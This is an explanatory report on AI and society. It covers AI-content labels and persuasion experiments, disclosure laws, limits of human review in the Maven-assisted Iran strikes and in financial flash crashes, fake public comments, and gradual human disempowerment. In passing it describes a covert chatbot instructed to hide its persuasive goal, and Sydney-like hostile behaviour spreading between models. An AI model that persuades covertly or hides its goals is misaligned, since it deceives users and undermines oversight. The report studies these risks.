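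For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded material from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. All of it carried standard marks, but the platforms labelled only 61% and commonly stripped the marks after upload. The researchers also had experts look for deepfakes, fakes that people could take for real, among posts on subjects such as elections and public health. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

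The upload test measured how platforms treat users who aren't hiding anything, but anyone who wants to deceive can choose a tool that adds no marks. Marks also do little for likes and shares, which contain no text or image to label. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* warns that people could mistake an AI agent's likes for real opinion, and proposes attaching verifiable labels to agents' actions as well as to what they write.

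Labelling only some posts may help deceivers. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites evidence that labels on some posts make nearby unlabelled ones seem more authentic. In an experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images, as intended. But people also became more receptive to false claims with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims with AI images. They seem to have judged the claims by the labels, which only describe how the images were made.

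In their study of Africa, Schroeder and colleagues point out that a falsehood may lose its online label as it spreads from social media to radio and word of mouth.

### Whether labels make AI less persuasive

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and didn't tell the rest who the author was. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. The difference in effect between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a range from −1.73 to 1.96, even though nearly everyone believed the label.

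Labels did not reduce persuasion in live conversation either. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label and a permanent banner saying that AI had generated the content. The label added almost no information, since at least 98% of participants in every group recognised that they were talking to a chatbot.

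A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. The shift fell by about half, to 6.3 points. Participants argued back more and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the disclosure reduced the shift, and the effect may wear off if people see such notices every day. They also required participants to stay for at least two rounds of conversation, whereas a voter who saw the notice might leave.

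These findings fit the earlier account of AI persuasion. If an AI persuades mainly through the information it provides, knowing that a machine wrote its arguments does not change how good they are. Labels might be much more useful against a false majority than in conversation. An account's support for a wind farm, for example, is evidence of public opinion only if a person is behind it, so a label should lead readers to stop counting it, though neither experiment tested this.

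The results are also relevant to the defensive bots that Schroeder and colleagues propose. Labeling such a bot as a bot should reduce its persuasiveness only a little, but fully stating its purpose might reduce it by about half.

A dishonest company could leave its real instructions out of the disclosure. Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could still catch it, because covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot says. A tester who posed first as a supporter of basic income and then as an opponent would have received opposite arguments from the researchers' own covert chatbot.

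### The law in December 2026

The European Union, California and China all have rules on manipulation or disclosure, but they place the duties on different people.

| Rule | Who has to act | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Anyone who sells or uses the AI system | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
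| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Companies that provide AI systems | Systems must let people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Companies that provide AI systems | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, including text | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations and professionals who use AI | Visible labels on deepfakes, and on text about public matters that nobody has reviewed | 2 August 2026 |
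| California's bot disclosure law | People who use bots to sell things or influence votes | Disclosure that the account is a bot | 1 July 2019 |
| China's labelling measures | AI providers, platforms and users | Visible labels, and marks in the file's metadata | 1 September 2025 |

The later date for older systems comes from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU governments formally adopted on 29 June 2026, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains. Some guides written before then, including one by Agent Liability EU, still give February 2027. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms the December date and puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities handle most of the enforcement.

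Article 5 bans AI manipulation only above a high threshold. The technique must materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Manipulating a patient into giving up treatment would presumably qualify. Shifting a million people's views on a tax policy by two points probably would not, because it would be hard to show significant harm to any of them.

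Article 50 has no such threshold. In guidelines issued in July, the European Commission (2026) lists AI bots on social networks among the systems the article covers. The Commission also says that AI agents must disclose whom they are acting for. This is more useful than a bare AI label, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr went further by revealing the instructions.

The exceptions matter a great deal for influence campaigns. The duty to tell people about the AI doesn't apply if a person properly reviews and sends each message, which excludes much of the human-run activity that OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed. People who use AI for purely private purposes don't have to label their deepfakes, even on social media. Platforms that only distribute other people's content have no duties under Article 50 either. The Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections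 and public debate. It suggests labels as one way to do this but, as Rijsbosch and colleagues explain, does not strictly require them.

It seems the rules could reach the French agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites, because it is a business inside the EU publishing AI-written text on public affairs. To avoid labelling its articles, it would need a real review of their substance and someone who takes legal responsibility for them. A Russian or Iranian state operator can ignore the labelling duty at little risk.

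California's law is narrower, applying to someone who uses a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. It would not cover a bot that campaigns against a wind farm when there is no vote on it. It also might not cover an account where a person writes some of the posts, because it defines a bot as an account whose activity is all or nearly all automated. The state's newer AI Transparency Act covers marks on images, video and audio, but not text.

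China's rules cover text and require platforms to check uploaded files for marks. If platforms find other signs of AI, they must label the content as suspected AI. This closes a gap that the EU AI Act leaves open, but it also requires platforms to judge unmarked posts, where they would face the same base-rate problem as any other detector.

### Limits on length and pace

A regulator might also consider limiting the length and pace of an AI's messages, since this removed the AI's advantage over expert debaters in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. The limit cut the AI's effect by about 30%. Disclosing the AI's instructions reduced the effect more in the study by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, although the two experiments aren't directly comparable. An AI that is only as persuasive as an expert can still hold thousands of conversations at once.

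A general limit would also annoy people who ask a chatbot to explain a contract or fix code. A limit on political persuasion alone would require someone to decide which conversations count as political. Campaign chatbots would be the easiest to regulate, but the ones that text voters already write only a sentence or so at a time.

On a public forum, an operator could get around a posting limit by adding accounts. If each account may post 20 times a day, a thousand accounts can post 20,000 times. Adler and colleagues suggest attaching such limits to personhood credentials, so that more posts would require more people, or at least more rented credentials. Even then, a pace limit could make bots harder to recognise, because slowing an AI down makes it seem more human.

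## What happens to human review when machines decide in seconds

Organisations that let AI prepare their decisions often have a person approve them. The protection this gives depends on how many decisions arrive, how many people review them and how long a proper review takes. Machines have outpaced people for longest in financial markets, where some price crashes end before anyone can notice them.

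### Skip, skim or queue

The share of decisions that people can properly examine is

share reviewed = reviewers × reviews per hour ÷ decisions per hour

up to a maximum of 100%. Ten people who need half an hour per case can examine 20 cases an hour. If 40 arrive, they can examine half. They can approve the other 20 unread, skim all 40 at 15 minutes each, or let the backlog grow by 20 an hour. Skipping and skimming are hard to spot from outside, because every decision still ends up with a signature. A queue is obvious, and managers will want to get rid of it.

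Reviewers also need some slack, because cases don't arrive evenly. In the simplest model from queueing theory, with one reviewer and cases that arrive at random,

average wait = time per review × load ÷ (1 − load)

where load is the share of the reviewer's capacity in use. With half-hour reviews, the average wait is 30 minutes at a load of 50%, four and a half hours at 90%, and more than two days at 99%. An office that keeps its reviewers busy nearly all the time will therefore have long queues, even if they can keep up on average.

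Hiring more reviewers increases the number of cases they can handle, but each review still takes just as long. If a decision has to take effect within a second, nobody can examine it first.

### A thousand targets in a day

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. They attacked more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of an AI-enabled system called Maven, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon, combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, suggests targets and helps plan strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds (The Washington Institute, *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, 2026).

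A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, or about 42 an hour. If we assume a proper check takes half an hour, about 21 people would have to be reviewing targets at any moment.

| People reviewing at any moment | Share of targets they can examine for half an hour | Time per target if they look at all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 86 seconds |
| 5 | 24% | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 48% | 14 minutes |
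| 21 | 100% | 30 minutes |

Twenty-one reviewers at a time, or 63 in eight-hour shifts, is not many for a large military. The pace of the first day therefore didn't make careful review impossible, and the checking didn't all have to happen that day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that fixed sites usually come from a list that the military has compiled over decades, with scrutiny from its lawyers, and that reviewers look at them again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Over 48 hours, ten or eleven people at a time could have given each target half an hour. The load later became lighter. The Washington Institute gives a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, which would need about seven people at a time.

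It is less clear how many people did check the targets. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation into cuts to the teams responsible for reducing harm to civilians. Across the Defense Department, these teams had shrunk by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and the regional command's team had gone from ten people to one. Working alone for eight hours, that person could examine 16 targets out of 1,000. Other staff also review targets, so the total share reviewed may have been higher. But Bloomberg's sources said that the pace had left less time for additional confirmations, and Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time for review was "exceedingly small".

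### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, and other counts differ slightly. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces hit the school. Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility, and in March President Trump blamed Iran. By 26 November the Pentagon hadn't published the findings of its investigation.

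The data errors are the least disputed part of the case. US databases listed the school's site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images suggest that by 2017 walls and separate entrances separated the school from the neighbouring base, and a 2018 image shows playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. According to Torpey, one analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

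Accounts conflict over Maven's part in the strike. In March Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the human analysts who had compiled the target list. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. In September officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on Maven was one of three failures, alongside bad intelligence and old imagery. They said Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some users had expected the software to flag outdated records. It is unclear why they expected this.

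Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Lawfare places more weight on the Pentagon's decision to scrap practices meant to prevent such mistakes.

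Several of these accounts could be true at once, since a person can approve a strike because of a wrong record that software passed along. The public doesn't know how long anyone looked at this target, what information they had, or whether they would have looked harder without Maven. A UN fact-finding mission didn't have those answers either, but it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target.

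More time would not necessarily have helped because, as Albergotti points out, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Someone who spends half an hour rereading a wrong record will probably still approve it, while a few minutes with a public map might reveal the mistake. The time in the table is only useful if reviewers can check a source the system didn't already use.

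People also made fatal mistakes under pressure long before AI. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

### Why reviewers agree with the machine

Reviewers with enough time and good information may still defer to the machine out of automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured how AI suggestions affect radiologists' judgment. The study asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct one about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%, even though the X-rays contained the information they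 needed to disagree.

Training in how AI works may not protect reviewers from its errors. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors who had completed such training six cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors with error-free advice.

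Deferring to a good system is partly reasonable. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and a reviewer examines 16 a day, the reviewer will see an error about once every 62 working days. Someone who has found nothing for three months will be tempted to look less closely. Reviewers also have to explain why they delayed a decision, but not why they agreed with the system.

Automation bias multiplies the effect of limited time:

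share of errors stopped = share reviewed × share of errors that reviewers notice

On the first day of the Iran war, ten reviewers spending half an hour on each target could have examined 48% of the targets. If they had noticed errors as often as the most experienced radiologists overcame a wrong suggestion, which was 45% of the time, they would have stopped 22% of the errors (0.48 × 0.45).

### Crashes that outrun traders

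Financial markets have the longest record of machines acting faster than people can review. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points in the afternoon and recovered most of the loss within minutes. That September, a joint report by the US market regulators described how a fund company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, without regard to price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and began passing them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, those traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

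The exchange's software then stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. The disorder lasted longer in individual shares. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' earlier values, including some at a penny a share. Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude that high-frequency algorithms made the crash worse but did not cause it. They add that such algorithms tend to react to the same public information in similar ways, so they act more alike than human traders do.

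People at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had 45 minutes to intervene in a software failure and made it worse. On 1 August 2012 the firm started using new software, which a technician had failed to install on one of eight servers. That server reactivated old code and kept sending orders. The firm sent more than four million orders into the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

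The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight shows how review failed at each stage. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once the losses began, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to make the same error as the eighth. The staff had the authority to stop the system, but they didn't understand what it was doing.

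Some events are over before a person can make any decision. The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, searched US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They found 18,520 cases, or about 14 per trading day, in which a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in total within 1.5 seconds. For comparison, they note that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realise that the king is in danger.

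Speed alone may not explain these events. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) finds that the dominant role is played by liquidity, which is how many people or programs are ready to trade near the current price. When few are, even a modest order can move the price a long way. But Henrichs and colleagues also note that fast trading makes it extremely difficult for anyone to step in. Most of these events hurt few people because each affected one share for a moment. In 2010, trading at similar speed spread trouble across the whole market.

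### Too many comments to read

Public bodies face a similar problem when they ask for people's views. They have months to decide, but software can send them more comments than their staff can read. In 2017 the US telecoms regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. At one minute each, reading them would take one person about 180 years of full-time work.

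New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission in its 2017 net neutrality proceeding were fake. Most came from two operations that didn't need a language model. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million comments against net neutrality rules, using real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million supporting the rules under invented names.

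Researchers could still separate out the originally worded comments because so much of the other text was copied or came from templates. Ryan Singel (2018) of Stanford University identified about 800,000 of these original comments and estimated that 99.7% of them opposed the repeal. The regulator repealed the rule anyway, so the flood probably did not decide the outcome, but it made the real comments easier to dismiss along with the fake ones.

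Language models can produce many comments without repeating the same wording. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early model to submit 1,001 comments on a health insurance proposal from Idaho, more than half of those received. People who tried to tell a selection of them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss told the government what he had done and withdrew the comments.

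A 2025 campaign in southern California shows how hard it has become to tell whose views public comments represent. The regional air quality agency had proposed rules to phase out gas heaters, and more than 20,000 comments opposing them arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertised an AI-powered advocacy platform. The board rejected the rules seven to five. The Los Angeles Times later reported that when staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the agency. That sample is too small to show how many of the comments were fake, and the comments may not have changed any votes. Many residents sincerely opposed the rules.

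AI can overload officials even when every sender is real. The Guardian reported in 2025 that a service in Britain called Objector offers residents AI-written objections to planning applications for £45. This helps people who can't afford a planning lawyer, but officials also have to check far more legal arguments, some of which may be wrong.

US agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in public comments rather than count the comments as votes. This limits the damage from a false majority, but only if someone finds the good arguments among thousands of comments.

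### Pauses and speed limits

After the 2010 crash, US regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares and later tightened the rules that stop the whole market. Trading now halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. These halts took effect four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

A fifteen-minute trading pause gives people time to read the news, talk to colleagues and decide whether to sell. The five-second pause in 2010 was far too short for this. It worked by interrupting the programs' reactions to each other, and it restored stability more than human choice. Too many pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300 in individual shares and funds, and traders struggled to price funds when some of the shares in them weren't trading.

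Tsvetkova and colleagues mention another proposal, to process trades more slowly, in batches. This would reduce the reward for being fastest. But a well-known version, by the economist Eric Budish and colleagues, would use intervals of around a tenth of a second, still too short for people to review individual trades.

The US military has no equivalent of a market halt. Brian Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that nothing requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike gravely harms civilians. Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. A pause then could not have helped the victims, but it could have let people recheck other targets whose records came from the same database. But an enemy might use the pause to recover, so commanders would resist a rule that applied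 automatically.

A rate limit gives reviewers time before the harm occurs. It turns the formula round:

maximum decisions per hour = reviewers × reviews per hour

With ten people and half-hour reviews, the limit would be 20 targets an hour, or 480 a day. Reviewers would again have a real choice, because no strike could go ahead until one of them had time to reject it. But the military would lose much of the speed it bought the system for.

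The usefulness of that speed depends on the task. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. By July, according to O'Connor, Admiral Cooper had reportedly told his superiors that the target list was mostly exhausted, and the war was still going on. But The Washington Institute cites a general who credits AI with getting threat warnings to pilots in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. A false warning may send a pilot on an unnecessary detour, so it makes sense to send warnings immediately and limit only the strikes.

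### Checking a sample

Reviewers who can't examine everything can examine a random sample. If an error affects a share e of all decisions, the chance of finding at least one example among n cases is

chance = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If an error affects 1% of decisions, a random sample of about 300 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one. That holds whether the system makes ten thousand decisions or ten million, so reviewing a sample remains practical however fast the machine is. At half an hour each, 300 cases take one person about four weeks.

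Checking a sample of decisions suits those that an organisation can reverse. A city that uses AI to award housing benefit could discover from a sample that the system keeps miscounting part-time wages. It could then correct the rule and pay the people it had wrongly refused. Officials would regain a real choice about the policy, though not about each case. For air strikes, sampling is a poor safeguard. If one target in 1,000 is a school, reviewers who check 48 at random have less than a 5% chance of finding it in time.

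Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards still helps people learn. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than in whether a human or a machine made the decision. To avoid automation bias, reviewers should reach their own answer before they see the system's.

### Using AI to check AI

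Software can also select which cases people review. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the Minab strike. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the system had already caught some anomalies.

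If the software flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, people could examine those 50 in 25 hours, rather than spending 500 hours on all of them. But the other 950 would probably get less attention than before, because reviewers would assume that the software had cleared them. Some Maven users reportedly expected the system to catch outdated records even before it had these functions.

A checker that relies on the same records as the original system will tend to miss the same errors. Maven still can't correct outdated entries in the military's main databases. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts favour checking targets against public sources such as Google Maps, which showed a school in Minab. This is more promising because those sources don't depend on the military's records.

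In public consultations, AI could group comments by argument, so officials could read a few hundred arguments instead of 20,000 emails. They would again be able to decide for themselves if they could also open the original comments and search for what the AI left out. The most useful comment may come from one engineer who noticed a mistake nobody else mentions, and software that looks for common themes could easily drop it.

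### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that help decide who receives welfare benefits or gets a job interview. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse their output, and stop them. A separate article requires organisations that use the systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and hiring.

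Article 14 would not apply to Maven even in Europe, because the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. It doesn't cover ordinary trading algorithms either, because they aren't on the Act's high-risk list. However, EU financial rules require trading firms to be able to cancel all their orders at once.

The article gives overseers the power to overrule the system, but it sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload. A benefits office could give a well-trained official full authority to reject the system's decisions and still assign that official 1,000 cases a day, which leaves about 29 seconds per case in an eight-hour day. A regulator could argue that this falls short of the effective oversight the law requires, but would first have to find out how the office works in practice.

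The strictest rule in Article 14 covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. If each person independently caught 45% of false matches, together they would catch 70%. But two people looking at the same pair of similar faces are likely to make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller.

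Regulators could ask how often overseers overrule a system, but a low rate could mean either that the system is very accurate or that nobody is checking. Airports tell the difference with software that inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. A benefits office could do the same by mixing cases with known errors into each official's workload, with a safeguard so that no real claimant is affected. Article 14 doesn't require such tests.

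## How people could lose influence over society without anyone manipulating them

People could lose influence over their society if employers and governments stopped needing them, even if people reviewed every decision an AI made. Researchers call this slow loss gradual disempowerment, and it requires no manipulator and no AI that seeks power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that it could happen.

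### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the question of why societies serve people at all. Slightly rearranged, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep it that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The rest comes from dependence. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to pass them on.
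3. As AI takes over this work, the dependence weakens, and so does deliberate influence. A strike achieves little if the employer can carry on without the strikers.
4. Competition rewards those who delegate. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and states feel the same pressure from their rivals.
5. Losses in one area weaken resistance in others. Companies that have replaced their workers can spend the profits on lobbying against limits on AI.
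6. People could therefore end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently.

The argument depends most on its second premise, which is hard to test because no society has ever run without its people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and that about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. These figures show how much the economy depends on people, but not that it serves them because of this dependence. Laws, elections and ordinary decency may do more to make the economy serve people than the argument implies.

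The outcome could be mild or severe. In what the researchers call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, or even grow richer, but have less say in how things are run. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts either loss as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. Dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to a permanent loss.

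### A state that no longer needs its citizens

In a hypothetical country, the government collects 120 billion a year in taxes, 90 billion from people's wages and spending and 30 billion from company profits. If half the population stops working and spending for a month, the government loses 3.75 billion in revenue, and companies lose much of their staff.

Over the next twenty years, AI takes over most paid work. The government still collects 120 billion, but 96 billion of it now comes from the profits of highly automated companies. The same protest costs the government 1 billion, and the companies keep running.

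Nobody in the government has to be hostile to the public, and ministers may well use the new revenue to pay everyone a basic income. But people then rely on a government that no longer needs their money. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the remedy for lost wages makes people more dependent on a state that has less reason to listen to them.

Governments have also always needed police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated weapons that simply followed orders would remove that check, and surveillance software could help the police stop a protest before it formed. Elections might continue, but ministers would ask AI what to propose, how to word it and what the existing law means. If a later government wanted to cut the basic income or restrict the vote, a tax revolt, a strike or a mutiny could no longer do much to stop it.

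The closest real evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from sources such as oil. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people there take less part in politics because they pay little tax, and the government can use the oil money to keep elites and the army loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, draws the same comparison but overstates it, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oil has paid for public services and many government jobs in Saudi Arabia and Oman, so those two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment.

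Norway, by contrast, was a democracy long before it found oil, and its governments still answer to voters. But it also taxes its citizens heavily and needs their work. Its history suggests that established institutions can survive a large oil income, but surviving when the state doesn't need people at all would be much harder.

### Sensible steps that are hard to reverse

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an "erosion of control" that starts with people depending on AI. A company first lets AI write emails and handle paperwork, then run projects, then supervise departments, and finally manage supply chains too complicated for any person to follow. Each step saves time or money. Once competitors do the same, business moves at a pace that only more AI can match, and staff forget how to do the work themselves. Turning the systems off then becomes as disruptive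 as shutting down a power grid.

Managers could gradually hand over most of their decisions without anyone ever proposing that they do so. If they hand over one in twenty of their remaining decisions every quarter, then after five years they make 36% of the decisions they used to make, and after ten years 13% (0.95⁴⁰).

This is sometimes easier to stop than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. Software flies airliners for most of a journey, yet regulators still require two pilots, and airlines have them practise in simulators so that they can take over. The rule survives partly because it binds every airline, so none can gain an advantage by dropping a pilot. Armies have no such regulator. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments would have to rely on AI because a military that refused to use it would be outmatched. Their account is therefore most convincing for war and for trade between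 rival states.

### Culture and politics at machine speed

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a kind of evolution, in which ideas, customs and stories compete to spread. Until now, these could spread only through people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed, which limited the damage. AI can now write, recommend and summarise, so in principle an idea could keep spreading without benefiting anyone who believes it.

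Fast bots speed up the search for ideas that catch on. A system that tests thousands of versions of a story may find the most gripping one before people learn to be wary of it. Society took decades to become more alert to spam and online radicalisation. Forethought, a research organisation, warns that attention-grabbing ideas could increasingly beat truthful ones as AI systems produce and pass on more of what people read.

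An early case was Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, including Llama 3.1 405B. The harm was small, but a pattern of text had spread from one AI system to others much as it is supposed to in LLM grooming, except that nobody had planned it.

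People read no faster than before, which limits how quickly AI-written text can change a culture. More text alone won't speed up the change, though better-tested text might. The limit disappears where AI also does the reading.

People could lose influence over politics even without fake accounts. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, imagine a resident who wants to save a forest from development but has no time, and asks an AI to write a comment to the authorities. The comment may not match what the resident thinks. Suppose the council then uses AI to summarise thousands of such comments, and a councillor uses it to write a speech in reply. Some UK MPs already appear to use AI for their speeches. Everyone in this debate is real, so there is no false majority, but no resident has had to answer a neighbour's objection. So far there is no good evidence that this has moved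 policy away from what people want.

### Whether people were ever in control

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) calls the argument one of the smarter ones on AI risk but questions whether humans were ever in control. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found evidence for this doubt when they examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002. They concluded that a majority of citizens generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organised interests.

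Kulveit and colleagues claim only that societies satisfy people's wishes to some degree, and that degree could still fall. If ordinary people have less influence than the argument assumes, they have less to lose but are also less able to prevent the loss.

Marginal Revolution's other objection is that AI systems are unlikely to collude. An individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but societies rarely unite that way. AI systems in China and America are also unlikely to conspire together, so the blog expects checks and balances to last. This is a good answer to fears of a plot, but the argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't involve one. Tractors replaced horses without any coordinated plan, because each farmer bought a tractor for his own reasons.

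### Property and votes without economic need

Unlike horses, people own things and can vote. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, argues that this makes a great difference. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own the companies and the computers, so AI's earnings would go to them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50%. The notes accept that wealth and power might end up with a few dozen owners and officials, but argue that this group would have AI advisers to warn them of trouble and would be small enough to agree on limits.

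The notes include a guess that, if AI reliably did what people intended, all humans losing power would be a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is little comfort to people who own no shares, since they would still lose influence to a few executives. This objection matters more for choosing a remedy, because if the main danger is a small elite, spreading ownership and limiting officials' powers will help more than keeping people in jobs that AI does better.

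Owners might also lose ground by being careful. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its enormous head start. Suppose cautious owners, who pay people to check their AI's decisions, hold 90% of all wealth and earn 5% a year. The other owners delegate everything and earn 8%. If both groups reinvest all their earnings, the second overtakes the first after 78 years. If delegating everything earned 30%, it would take about ten years. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much human checking costs, and nobody has measured that for a whole economy. Wealth in this example also only shifts from some people to others, unless the second group's AI has stopped acting in their interests.

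Pensioners show that votes can protect people whose work the economy doesn't need. Democratic governments are often reluctant to cut pensions, although most pensioners have stopped working. But pensioners vote alongside younger relatives who work and expect to retire one day, so their success is weaker evidence that votes would protect people in a country where hardly anyone works.

### Resistance

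In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were. Jedlička also expects the United States, Europe and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

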